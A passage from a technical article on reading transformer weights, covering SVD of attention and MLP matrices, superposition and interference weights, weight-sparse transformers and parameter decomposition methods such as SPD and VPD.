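| Layer 22, head 3 | None | Cold; rain; dogs; killing and the undead |
| Layer 22, head 2 | None | Some for punctuation, many with no clear theme |

MLP layers covered a wider mix of subjects. Millidge and Black suggest this is because the model has only 24 MLP layers. The directions in MLP layers also stayed meaningful further down the ranking. In GPT-2 medium, an OV matrix has only 64 directions, and the lists often became worse after about the thirtieth. In MLP layers, many lists were still clear after the fiftieth, but most had lost their theme by the hundredth.

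The two researchers measured how common clear themes were by judging the first 40 directions of every MLP input matrix in GPT-2 medium. Judging all 960 directions took about six hours. They accepted a direction if roughly 70 to 80 percent of its top tokens fitted one theme, and rejected it if the tokens suggested several. Most directions were unclear in roughly the first five layers, and the share of clear ones rose almost steadily with depth. They estimate that 70 to 80 percent of the top 50 directions in the later layers are highly interpretable.

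Judging 50 directions by hand for each OV matrix in the same model would have taken about 100 hours, so they tried to automate the work with GPT-3, a larger OpenAI model. Their first prompt included example answers, such as that most words in a list beginning "Pupp, Dog, dog, kitten" relate to animals and that the words in a list beginning "past, oats, properties, blem" share no meaning. GPT-3 often gave themes that the words did not share, so they used a second prompt to have it check each answer. They counted a direction as interpretable only if it passed both steps.

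Millidge and Black ran this test on the first 30 directions of each MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, medium and large. The share that passed rose from about 40 to 50 percent in early layers to 80 to 90 percent in late ones. This matches the trend they had found by hand, but the two methods gave different results for which directions are clear. When they judged by hand, the first direction was usually unclear, the middle ones were the clearest, and the share of clear directions then fell. With GPT-3, the share stayed at about 70 to 80 percent across all 30. They call this difference a major inconsistency.

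One example in the GPT-3 prompt may explain part of the gap between the automated and human results. It lists common words and punctuation marks, such as "the", "and" and a comma, and labels them as mostly prepositions. The first direction often produces this kind of list, which the human judges rejected. The automated percentages are therefore probably too high for the first direction, and perhaps for others. The researchers also suspected that GPT-3 found too many themes, and adding a single example to the prompt could make its answers much worse.

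In GPT-2 medium, Millidge and Black found fewer clear directions in the MLP output matrices than in the input matrices. They could not explain this difference, which did not appear in the other two model sizes. They had no success with QK matrices, and suggest this may be because attention often depends on grammar or position instead of meaning.

Induction heads show why a QK matrix might produce meaningless lists. If an induction head treated every token exactly alike, all the singular values of its QK matrix would be equal, and no direction would matter more than any other.

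### Removing a direction from the weights

Because SVD writes a matrix as a sum, a researcher can delete one piece and keep the others:

M′ = M − σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ.

In the 2 × 2 example, deleting the first piece leaves a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (4, −3), which maps v₁ to zero.

Millidge and Black deleted the direction for fire from head 3 in layer 22 and gave the model a prompt that strongly suggested the word "fire". The log-probability of "fire" fell much more than when they deleted other directions from the same head, and it rose when they deleted the direction for ice. This is better evidence than the word lists because the labels predicted how the model would behave.

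However, deleting one direction rarely changed the model's overall behavior. Millidge and Black attribute this to redundancy, since many layers seem to process the same subject. The edited head was also close to the output, where a direction's word list should predict its effect most accurately.

The researchers also built a search tool that converts a set of words into a vector and finds the weight directions most similar to it. When they searched for a direction using its own top tokens, the cosine similarity was only about 0.5, so the vector built from those tokens accounts for a quarter of the direction's squared length (0.5² = 0.25). Some of the loss comes from converting between words and directions, which the researchers hoped to improve. Still, the test suggests that a short word list leaves out much of the direction it describes.

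### Objections to the word lists

People are good at finding themes in lists of words, so some of the directions might only look meaningful. Millidge and Black replied by applying their method to random matrices, which produced no themes, so the projection doesn't give every direction a theme. But this is an easy test to pass, because a random matrix lacks everything that a trained head has learned. A harder test would compare the SVD directions with random mixtures of the same head's directions. Another reader pointed out that SVD finds similar themes in a table of how often each word occurs in each document. A theme might therefore reflect only which words tend to occur together.

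The signs of the directions are arbitrary. Reversing both vectors in a piece changes nothing, because

(−u)(−v)ᵀ = uvᵀ,

so software may return either version. In the four-word vocabulary above, reversing (1, 0) moves "ice" to the top of the list. Millidge and Black therefore listed the tokens at both ends of each direction, and often found a theme at each. Sometimes the themes were opposites, such as fire and ice. The two ends share one direction, though, so deleting it affects both.

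A more serious problem arises when two singular values are equal. The matrix then stretches every combination of the two input directions by the same factor. Any pair of perpendicular directions in the plane they span is equally valid, so the software's choice of pair is arbitrary.

Nearly equal values cause trouble too, because a tiny change in the weights can turn the directions a long way. For example:

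```
2.00  0.01        1.01  0.01
0.01  1.00        0.01  1.00
```

Without the off-diagonal entries of 0.01, both matrices would have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Adding these entries rotates them by about 0.6 degrees in the first matrix and about 32 degrees in the second.

A reader raised this objection because the original plot of an OV matrix's singular values seemed to show nearly all of them at the same height. Millidge and Black replied that the scale was misleading because the sharp drop to zero after the 64th value had flattened the rest of the curve. In a corrected plot, the values decline roughly exponentially to about 0.6, and the two researchers considered none close enough to its neighbours to cause the problem. The values are therefore not nearly all equal, but many of the gaps between them may still be small. If 64 values fell at a constant rate from 10 to 0.6, each would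 be only about 4 percent smaller than the one before.

According to the documentation for *SVDInterpreter*, a TransformerLens tool for repeating the analysis, numerical instability makes the directions inconsistent across devices, and the software's default settings don't reproduce the original findings very well. Arbitrary signs and small gaps between singular values could both contribute to the variation between devices.

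The strongest direction is often one of the hardest to interpret. In GPT-2, the tokens at its two ends are usually the most common and the least common ones. Davis Brown, who had applied SVD to convolutional networks, reported a similar pattern in the image classifier VGG-16. Its strongest direction tended to respond to fur or hair, which many of the network's categories share. SVD ranks directions by how much they stretch their input, so a feature common to many inputs can rank first even if it carries little information about any one of them.

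### Three features in two dimensions

SVD also can't return a direction for every feature of a layer in superposition, even with better numerical methods, because its directions are always at right angles to each other.

The simplest example has three equally strong features in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

Suppose that a matrix reads each feature and writes it back along the same direction, as a head that copies all three might do. The matrix is

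M = f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ + f₃f₃ᵀ,

and the sum comes to

```
1.5   0
 0   1.5
```

Both singular values are 1.5, so SVD returns an arbitrary perpendicular pair of directions. One of them might match a feature, but only by chance. The three features can't be recovered from M alone, because any other pair or triple of evenly spread directions with the right strengths would have produced the same matrix.

Giving the features unequal strengths helps only a little. With strengths of 3, 2 and 1, the singular values are about 3.9 and 2.1, and because they differ, the singular directions are well defined. Ignoring sign, the first direction is 15 degrees from f₁, the strongest feature, and the second is 15 degrees from f₃, the weakest. Feature f₂ is 45 degrees from both directions, even though it is twice as strong as f₃.

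The word lists could also be misleading in this case. A direction 15 degrees away from a feature has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with it, so both would probably produce nearly the same top tokens. A reader would see two clear themes and have no reason to suspect a third feature.

Millidge and Black agreed that SVD can't recover every feature of a layer in superposition. They hoped it might still find a reasonable fraction of them, or a useful average where a model places related features close together. They also noted that they had decomposed weights rather than activations, and that one matrix doesn't have to use every feature in the residual stream.

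Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) tested this last possibility in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*. They trained a toy model to store 20 features in ten dimensions. Without an attention head, the features settled into ten pairs that pointed in opposite directions. They then added a head that had to attend whenever one particular feature was present at the destination and another at the source. After training, those two features matched the first pair of singular vectors of the head's QK matrix and had become perpendicular to all the other features.

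The result also held with 100 features in 50 dimensions. The head used 20 pairs of features with different strengths, and all 40 features lined up with SVD directions. When the head had to use more pairs than it had dimensions, the least important pairs began to share directions, but most directions still matched a feature.

These results are consistent with the three-feature example. A head that used only f₁ would have the matrix f₁f₁ᵀ, and SVD would recover f₁ exactly, however the other features were arranged. SVD fails when one matrix uses all three. It is therefore most likely to work on matrices that use few features, and it separates those features more easily when their strengths differ.

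It is harder to check real models, because nobody knows their features in advance. Franco and colleagues instead tested a consequence of their theory. SVD splits an attention score into separate contributions,

sᵢⱼ = Σₖ σₖ (xᵢ · uₖ)(vₖ · xⱼ),

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the stream vectors at the destination and the source. If each direction represents a feature and only a few relevant features are present, a few of these contributions should account for most of the score.

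They examined Pythia-160M, a small language model, on a task that requires completing a sentence with the right name. For each head, they measured how far the attended position's score exceeded the average score of the other positions. One to four directions were typically enough to explain the difference, though some heads needed many more. When they randomly rotated the SVD directions but kept the singular values, the pattern disappeared. This harder test, which the word lists lacked, shows that the particular directions matter, but not that each one is a feature.

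The study also suggests that Millidge and Black's failure to interpret QK matrices came more from projecting the singular vectors onto the vocabulary than from SVD itself. A direction can determine where a head attends even if its top tokens look meaningless.

### Tracing circuits through single directions

The composition scores that Elhage and colleagues used gave one number for each pair of heads, which can hide a connection that uses only a few directions. Suppose two heads each have 64 equally strong directions and share exactly one. They could communicate perfectly along that direction, but their composition score would be 1/64, or about 0.016, which is below the random baseline of 0.036 for a 768-dimensional stream.

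In *Talking Heads* (2024), Merullo and colleagues found that attention heads in different layers communicate through small parts of the residual stream defined by the singular vectors of the heads' weight matrices.

In *Beyond Components* (NeurIPS 2025), Ahmad, Joshi and Modi instead looked inside single heads and MLP layers. They decomposed every matrix in GPT-2 small, gave each direction a mask between 0 and 1, and trained the masks to switch off as many directions as possible while keeping the model's predictions the same. In most matrices, a switched-off direction received its input from an altered version of the sentence rather than the real one.

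The model's three tasks were to complete a sentence with the right name, predict a number greater than an earlier one, and choose a pronoun that fits a person's name.

| Task | Directions switched off | Accuracy with masks | Accuracy of full model | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 91.3% | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater number | 95.2% | not applicable | not applicable | 0.33 |
| Pronouns | 96.8% | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

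The pronoun result is impressive, but the result for numbers is much weaker. An exact-match score of 0.33 hardly fits the paper's claim that pruning had "minimal impact".

Ahmad and colleagues also examined head 9.6, which earlier studies had linked to the name task. One of its directions separates names such as "Mary" from actions such as "gave", and another responds to names in general. The strongest direction responds more than 20 times as much to the first token of a text as to any later one. This response depends on position, so a word list would not reveal it. That may be one reason the strongest direction is so often hard to interpret.

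These findings depend on running the model, both to train the masks and to name the directions. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal justification for assuming that SVD directions correspond to meaningful operations. They tested only one small model on simple tasks, so the method might not work on larger models or harder problems.

### The weakest directions

Another NeurIPS paper from 2025, *Small Singular Values Matter*, challenges the assumption that the strongest directions matter most, which researchers make when they list only the top 30 or 50. It compares the singular values of trained transformers with those of random matrices, which follow a predictable distribution, and treats any departure from that distribution as a sign of learning. The largest values departed from it, as expected, but so did the smallest. Setting these values to zero made the models' predictions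 much worse than removing values from the middle of the range.

Two of the studies above agree with this. In Pythia, Franco and colleagues found that the directions with the smallest singular values often contributed most to a head's attention. In GPT-2, the directions that Ahmad and colleagues selected with their masks preserved the model's behaviour much better than the same number of top-ranked directions. One reason is that a direction's effect depends on its input as well as its singular value. A direction with a singular value of 0.5 and an input of 20 contributes 10, while one with a singular value of 5 and an input of 1 contributes 5.

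### MLP layers

In *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (ICML 2026), Xue and Andrzejak return to the MLP weights, which had been hard to interpret with other methods. They treat each SVD component as a "detector" that recognizes a pattern in the input, paired with an "effector" that determines what the component writes. They then measure each component's direct contribution to the model's predictions. In experiments on the GPT-2 family, they report that this finds the main pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that require training, such as sparse autoencoders.

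Singular value decomposition is fast, but the nonlinearity makes MLP layers harder to divide than OV matrices. A piece of the input matrix usually affects many neurons, so two pieces that are independent in the weights can interact inside the layer. The orthogonal directions of a large MLP matrix are also poorly suited to a layer that uses more features than it has dimensions.

Manvi and Tajreen tried to loosen this restriction by cutting each matrix into blocks of columns and applying SVD to each block, since directions from different blocks need not be perpendicular. For each direction, they measured the share of the layer's actual output that lay along it and subtracted the share along a random direction. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, this difference averaged 0.122 for the MLP output directions from blocks and 0.015 for those from the whole matrix.

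This comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of blocks. With the default settings, the MLP output matrix has 18 blocks and yields 36 directions. The shares of 36 perpendicular directions can't add up to more than 1, so their average can't exceed 1/36, or about 0.028. Directions from different blocks can point almost the same way, so the average can count the same output several times. The researchers also report that all 182 matrices they examined passed their tests, but their program tried several settings and kept the best result that passed.

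Other recent work also reads words from weights but chooses the directions differently. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies SVD to attention heads in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and describes each direction with a weighted combination of up to five short phrases. It describes one head's strongest direction with "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter", so the first direction isn't always hard to interpret.

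*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) replaces SVD with a search for directions that produce clear word lists. The researchers noticed that when a neuron strongly promotes one concept, a few tokens have much more extreme scores than the rest. Their method, ROTATE, repeatedly rotates a neuron's weight vector to make a few scores stand out as much as possible, which splits a polysemantic neuron into several directions. It needs no text and doesn't run the model. ROTATE selects directions partly for the quality of their word lists, so a clear list is weaker evidence than it was for SVD. Stronger evidence would come from changing those directions and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected from the words.

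## How superposition makes individual weights misleading

Superposition makes neurons hard to name, and it also makes the weights between features misleading. When a layer stores features in overlapping directions, the connections between those features overlap too. Even with a perfect list of features, a researcher who multiplies out the weight matrices will therefore find connections that serve no purpose in the network.

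### Storing more features than dimensions

In InceptionV1, researchers had to infer superposition from the behaviour of neurons, because nobody knew which features the network used. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by training very small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen.

The input x is a list of n features. Each one is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the n features into m dimensions, its transpose expands them again, and a bias and a ReLU remove some of the noise:

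x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Training adjusts W and b to make x′ match x, and errors on important features count for more. Column i of W is the direction that stores feature i. Entry (i, j) of WᵀW is the dot product of directions i and j, so it gives the effect of feature j on the model's estimate of feature i. Perpendicular directions have a dot product of zero, but at most m directions can all be perpendicular to each other in m dimensions.

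The smallest case has two equally important features and one dimension. The model can store the first feature and omit the second, with W = (1, 0), or store the two in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1). In the second case, WᵀW is

```
 1  -1
-1   1
```

If the first feature is 0.8 and the second is zero, the totals are 0.8 and −0.8. The ReLU turns the −0.8 into zero, so the outputs match the features exactly. If the features are 0.8 and 0.5, the outputs are 0.3 and 0, which is wrong for both.

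Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active. With no bias, the shared arrangement makes errors only when both features are active, and its average squared error is p²/3. A model that omits the second feature does best by always outputting that feature's average value, which gives an error of p/3 − p²/4. Omission is better when the features are always active (0.083 against 0.333), but when they are active a tenth of the time, sharing gives an error about nine times smaller (0.003 against 0.031).

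Elhage and colleagues trained models to store two features in one dimension, varying the features' sparsity and importance. As these changed, the models switched abruptly between omitting the second feature, storing it opposite the first, and giving it the whole dimension. This largely matched the predictions from a direct calculation of the losses.

The ReLU is essential to superposition in this model. A linear version keeps only the m most important features, in perpendicular directions, however sparse the data are. The ReLU makes negative interference harmless when one feature is active at a time, and a slightly negative bias also removes small amounts of positive interference. With 20 features in five dimensions, the ReLU model also kept only the five most important on dense data. As the data became sparser, the model stored more features, and the less important ones were the first to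 share dimensions.

To measure how much room each feature gets, the researchers defined its dimensionality as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where Wᵢ is the feature's direction, Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length one, and the sum includes the feature itself. A feature with its own dimension scores 1, and each member of an opposite pair scores 1/2. For three features at 120 degrees, each scores 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.

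In models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at such fractions. Besides pairs and triangles, the features formed tetrahedra (3/4), pentagons (2/5) and square antiprisms (3/8). Opposite pairs were common over a wide range of sparsity. Elhage and colleagues suspected that these shapes were partly peculiar to the toy model, and even there, unequal features distorted them.

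*Toy Models of Superposition* also reports a result that probably matters more for reading weights. Its models tended to use perpendicular directions for features that occur together and overlapping directions for features that never do, with a tendency toward negative overlap. The largest overlaps may therefore be between unrelated features, as when InceptionV1 stored cars in its dog neurons.

The researchers also tried a version with a ReLU on the compressed layer, which makes its neurons a natural basis for representing features. As sparsity increased, neurons went from representing one feature each to representing several, and a single model could contain both kinds of neuron. This may explain why the OpenAI team found clean curve detectors in the same network as neurons that respond to both cats and cars.

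### From overlapping directions to false connections

Suppose a layer stores n features along directions d₁, …, dₙ, each of length one, and feature j has strength xⱼ on some input. The layer's activations are then the sum of all the xⱼdⱼ. A later unit that needs only the first feature can use d₁ as its input weights, and its total is

x₁ + Σⱼ (d₁ · dⱼ)xⱼ,

where j runs over the other features. The unit has the intended weight of 1 from the first feature, but it also has a weight of d₁ · dⱼ from every other feature. These are interference weights. The unit has no use for them, and it could get rid of them only if d₁ were perpendicular to all the other directions.

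Suppose a network represents 10,000 features as random directions in 1,000 dimensions. The dot product of two such directions averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√1000, or about 0.03. A unit meant to read one feature therefore also has a small spurious weight on each of the other 9,999. The squares of these spurious weights add up to about 10, while the square of the intended weight is 1, so about 91 percent of the unit's squared weight is interference.

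Suppose that 20 of the other features are active at strength 1. Their contributions have random signs and partly cancel, so the noise has a typical size of √(20/1000), or about 0.14. With a bias of −0.5, the unit fires when its own feature is present and almost never otherwise. The noise exceeds 0.5 about once in 5,000 cases, so if the layer had one such unit for each of the 10,000 features, about two would fire by mistake. If all the features were active at once, the typical noise would be 3.2, much larger than the signal.

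The network can therefore work well on sparse inputs even though its full weight table is mostly interference. A table for 10,000 units has 100 million entries, and only 10,000 of them are intended. Only a few of the unintended entries affect any one input, but the table lists every pair of features, including those that never occur together.

In this example, a reader could still find the intended weights by their size, because the largest spurious weight in a row would be only about 0.12. But a network also needs weak connections, and an intended weight of 0.05 would be smaller than about 1,100 spurious weights in the same row. The directions in a trained network also aren't random. If training concentrates overlap among features that are never active together, some spurious weights could be much larger than 0.12.

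### Tests in toy models

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) returned to the 2022 model and treated WᵀW as a table of virtual weights. In the ideal circuit, each feature would connect only to itself. They describe the work as an informal note whose claims deserve low confidence.

Interference can be defined in two ways. Under the first definition, it is the difference between the observed weight and the ideal weight that a network without superposition would have. The second is based on how the loss changes when a single weight is removed. The weight is real if the loss gets worse, and interference if the loss stays the same or improves. The two definitions can give different results. If the ideal weight is 0.5 and the observed weight is 0.3, the interference is −0.2 under the first definition, but the whole weight may count as real under the second.

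In the first experiment, they stored 100 features in 20 dimensions, with each feature active 2 percent of the time. They trained a second copy from a different random start and compared the two weight tables. The real weights were clearly positive in both copies, while an interference weight in one copy was unrelated to the corresponding weight in the other. They had stopped training early because the results then looked more like those from a real language model. After longer training, the real weights agreed perfectly and the interference weights still did not.

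Here the real weights were also the large ones, which makes the problem too easy. In an earlier Anthropic study of a one-layer language model, a feature for base64 (a way of encoding data as text) had real and apparently spurious weights of similar size. To reproduce this overlap, Olah and colleagues gave the toy model a harder circuit to imitate:

y = ReLU(Ax + v),

where A is a sparse random matrix with blocks along its diagonal. They compressed 128 features into 16 dimensions, with separate matrices for compression and expansion. The real and interference weights now overlapped strongly, so no cutoff by size could separate them. But the researchers could not find a version in which this and the other patterns they wanted to reproduce survived training to convergence, so the toy model supports only a limited conclusion about fully trained networks.

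Testing every weight by removal isn't practical in a large model. A dictionary of 10 million features, fewer than Anthropic was already using, allows 100 trillion connections from one layer's features to another's. Olah and colleagues compared measures that take less compute to show whether a weight is real: its size, its average effect, its average effect counting strongly active targets more heavily, and how often it has any effect. They checked these measures against the weights whose removal raised the loss by more than 0.0001. The results were much more promising when they looked at how much of the total benefit a measure recovered instead of how many real weights it found, since many real weights hardly matter.

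Olah and colleagues think safety researchers can probably ignore interference weights when studying what a model has learned to do, though they aren't fully convinced. Interference weights still affect the output. In the 2022 toy models, vulnerability to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause errors, more than tripled as superposition formed. An attacker can add small amounts of many features at once so that their combined interference is large.

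### Tests in a small language model

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) looked for the same effect in a transformer trained on ordinary English and code. The model has one layer, four attention heads, 1,024 MLP neurons, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. The researchers left out normalization so that every path is a fixed product of matrices.

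They replaced the MLP neurons with the features of a transcoder, an auxiliary network trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output using a few active features from a large dictionary. They then multiplied out all the connections among tokens, positions, features and logits, which produced the 331 million virtual weights mentioned earlier. Tokens and logits are especially useful for this test because their meaning is certain, so if a weight from one token to the logit of another makes no sense, a badly chosen feature can't be the reason.

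The researchers gave each weight two scores. Its effectiveness measures how much it changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. For a weight w that leads directly to one logit, the score is

½w² × the average of s²p(1 − p),

where s is the activation at the source and p is the probability that the model gives to the target token. Suppose that the source is a token, so that s is 1 whenever it appears. At those positions, a weight of 3 to a token with a probability of one in a million scores about 0.0000045, while a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.2 scores 0.08. The larger weight is almost irrelevant because other paths have already ruled out its target.

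The second score, helpfulness, is the average rise in the loss when the researchers remove the weight. It is close to a direct test of whether a weight is real, but it takes a lot of computation. They computed effectiveness for all the weights over about 537 million tokens, and helpfulness for a random sample of 7,765 weights over a billion tokens.

For example, the model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" leads to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight is slightly harmful, and it is about a thousand times less effective than the best weights from "IN". Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size removed "utions" from the top results and raised "E" to second place. The other top tokens were plausible continuations in capital letters.

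The size of a weight is sometimes a useful guide. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights led to Chinese characters and punctuation and were helpful. But the largest weights of a feature for the ends of French and other European words led to pieces of Arabic script. Ranking by effectiveness instead of size moved the Arabic-script weights down, although some harmful weights remained among the helpful ones.

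A weight can also mislead because another path cancels its effect. One feature fires on line breaks in blocks of computer code, yet its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. These positions also affect the feature through attention, in almost exactly the opposite direction, so the two paths together add a nearly constant bias. The useful information is in the negative weights. Spaces and line breaks receive similar input from the surrounding code, but strong negative weights from the space tokens keep the feature from firing on spaces.

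Across the whole model, about 48 percent of the sampled weights were helpful on average, 13 percent had no effect, and the rest were harmful. The total benefit from the helpful weights was about 13 times the total harm from the harmful ones. Nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful.

Turner and colleagues found that removing the least effective 70 percent of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, from about 3.4. Removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07 but still left about 50 million weights to explain, in a model with 2.9 million parameters. When they kept only 1 percent, roughly as many weights as the model has parameters, the model performed much worse.

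They doubt that a better score would help much, because too many weights really are helpful. They suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units. For instance, if many tokens behave alike because they all end a word, a description in terms of word endings could replace many separate weights with a few.

### Whether the weights alone can separate real from false connections

A reader generally can't tell from the weights alone whether a connection is useful or is interference, because that depends partly on which features occur together in the data. In the two-feature model, the weight of −1 between the features is interference because its only effect is to do harm when both are active. In the circuit for dog heads, a negative weight between left-facing and right-facing heads is useful because it suppresses false evidence.

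A value far larger than all the others in its row is more likely to be real, as in the random-direction example. Agreement between two separately trained networks is another sign, and a researcher could check it without running either network on new inputs. But the comparison requires a second trained network and a way to match its features to those of the first. In the toy model, the features matched automatically because they were the inputs.

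Researchers can also use activation data to rule out many false connections with little effort. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers found that many virtual weights link features that were never active together over millions of tokens. These weights, whatever their size, had no effect when the model processed that text.

Researchers have responded to superposition in several ways. Some leave the network unchanged and read only the strongest connections between learned features. Others train a new network with so few weights that features cannot easily overlap. Still others divide an existing network's matrices into parts that they can switch off separately.

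### Reading weights between learned features

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes WeightLens, a method that names transcoder features from their weights. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines what activates it, and a decoder direction, which it writes to the residual stream. The virtual weight from an earlier feature to a later one is the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder direction and the later feature's encoder direction.

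WeightLens is based on the assumption that only outlier connections are meaningful. For each feature, it multiplies the encoder direction by the embedding matrix and keeps the tokens whose scores lie at least 4 standard deviations from the mean in GPT-2, or 4.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. It then finds earlier features with unusually strong connections, using a threshold of 3, and adds the tokens that describe them. Finally, it runs the model on the candidate tokens and keeps only those that activate the feature.

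The test run is necessary because even if all the connections were normally distributed noise, one or two of GPT-2's 50,000 tokens would lie more than 4 standard deviations above the mean by chance. It catches these chance matches among input tokens. The method can also list output tokens that the feature promotes, but it has no way to check them.

The strict threshold must also discard many real connections. In the tiny language model, the largest weight from "IN" was the one to "utions", and it was only about three times the typical weight. A rule like this would probably have discarded it, along with the smaller but useful weight to "E".

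Golimblevskaia and colleagues report that WeightLens descriptions match or exceed those of existing methods for features that respond to particular tokens whatever the context. WeightLens needs no large collection of text and no second language model to write the descriptions, but it does need transcoders trained on the model's activations. It also doesn't reliably describe features that depend on context. For those, the researchers use a companion method, CircuitLens, which records activations on text and traces what caused them.

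### Training transformers with mostly zero weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI changed the network instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread a feature over many of them. The team could also widen the stream without adding nonzero weights, which reduced the need for features to share coordinates.

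To test whether this made the models easier to understand, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of neurons and channels, that could do it with everything else fixed at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on general text. Removing only the circuit severely harmed performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

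In the circuit for quotation marks, one neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers might eventually find such circuits without examples of the task. They found this one with examples, though, and some of its parts responded to other things in the wider training data.

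The researchers used a second circuit to predict a mistake the model would make. To decide whether a list is nested inside another, the model detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the tokens so far and compares the average with a threshold. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 100 tokens give only 0.02. The model should therefore fail to recognize nesting in long lists, and it did, as did dense models of similar ability.

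The researchers describe their sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They struggled to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also trained sparse models to imitate the internal activations of existing dense ones, but call those results preliminary. According to Turner and colleagues, a later replication by Drori found that small, readable circuits in sparse models can still misrepresent what the model computes.

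Small circuits for chosen tasks don't show what a single weight does when the model performs other tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied this using weights sampled from the MLP layers of four models. They set a weight to zero, found the places in a text where the predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short rule describing those places, such as "the current token is a number between 200 and 210."

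They then removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. For example, if removing it completely raises the loss by 10 units, and restoring it where the rule applies leaves a rise of 2, the rule recovers 80 percent of the effect. They also restored the weight only where the rule did not apply, which should recover almost nothing. A rule passed if it recovered at least 75 percent, its opposite recovered at most 25 percent, and it applied to no more than half of all positions. The last condition excludes rules that are nearly always true.

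The table gives the share of nonzero weights with a rule that passed when tested on text the language model had not seen. The last column includes only those with a reliably high average over ten separate samples of text.

| Model | Passed on one sample | Passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model, short stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model, short stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
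| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, an ICML 2026 paper that appears to report the same experiment, gives ranges of 17 to 35 percent for sparse models and 5 to 9 percent for dense ones, which match the easier test. The stricter test shows the advantage of sparse models more clearly, but leaves at least 85 percent of their nonzero weights without a reliable rule. Weights with a large effect passed more often, and in the sparse models about a quarter of them did. Such a rule describes when a weight matters but doesn't explain what the weight contributes in those situations.

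### Decomposing the weights into components

Parameter decomposition starts from an ordinary trained network and looks for better units than its individual weights. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) writes all the network's parameters as a sum of components, chosen so that each is simple and only a few are needed on any input. Every component is as large as the whole network, which makes the method expensive. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) reduces the cost by dividing each weight matrix separately:

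W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece reads one direction and writes another, as in singular value decomposition (SVD). But the directions need not be perpendicular, and there can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so SPD could return all three features in a plane that SVD could not separate. To choose among the many possible sets of pieces, SPD runs the network and looks for a set whose pieces can be removed when they aren't in use. Researchers had applied SPD to toy models and one layer of GPT-2 small.

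*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a complete four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), trains an auxiliary network to give each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 at every token. The model's predictions should then stay the same when each piece is multiplied by any number between its g and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 must therefore stay unchanged, while a piece with an importance of 0 can be kept, scaled down or removed.

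This test is demanding because it allows every combination. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a weaker test might classify both as unimportant. Removing only one changes the prediction, so VPD has to count both as important. SPD tries random combinations, and VPD also searches for the combinations that do the most damage.

The researchers divided the model's 24 weight matrices, excluding the embedding and unembedding, into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were used. Processing a token took 205 of the used pieces on average, or about 2 percent. Many pieces had a clear role. For example, one piece of a value matrix responds to "and", "or" and "but". The number of pieces used hardly changed when the researchers allowed up to eight times as many as in the smallest run. In transcoders, by contrast, larger dictionaries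 split broad features into narrower ones.

VPD also dealt with computations that several attention heads share. Most query and key pieces spanned all six heads of a layer. In the second layer, one query piece and one key piece produced much of the attention to recent tokens, both in the head that mainly attends to the previous token and in other heads. Bushnaq and colleagues calculated the strength of such a pairing almost entirely from the weights, but took its sign from the pieces' average activations on text.

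The decomposition is still a rough copy of the model. The original has a loss of 2.71, and the pieces together give 2.72. With only the pieces of nonzero importance switched on at each token, the loss rises to 2.94, which the original reached after about 12 percent of its training. The model withstood a short search for damaging combinations fairly well, but a search of 160 steps or more destroyed its predictions. The researchers don't expect even a good decomposition to resist such searches completely.

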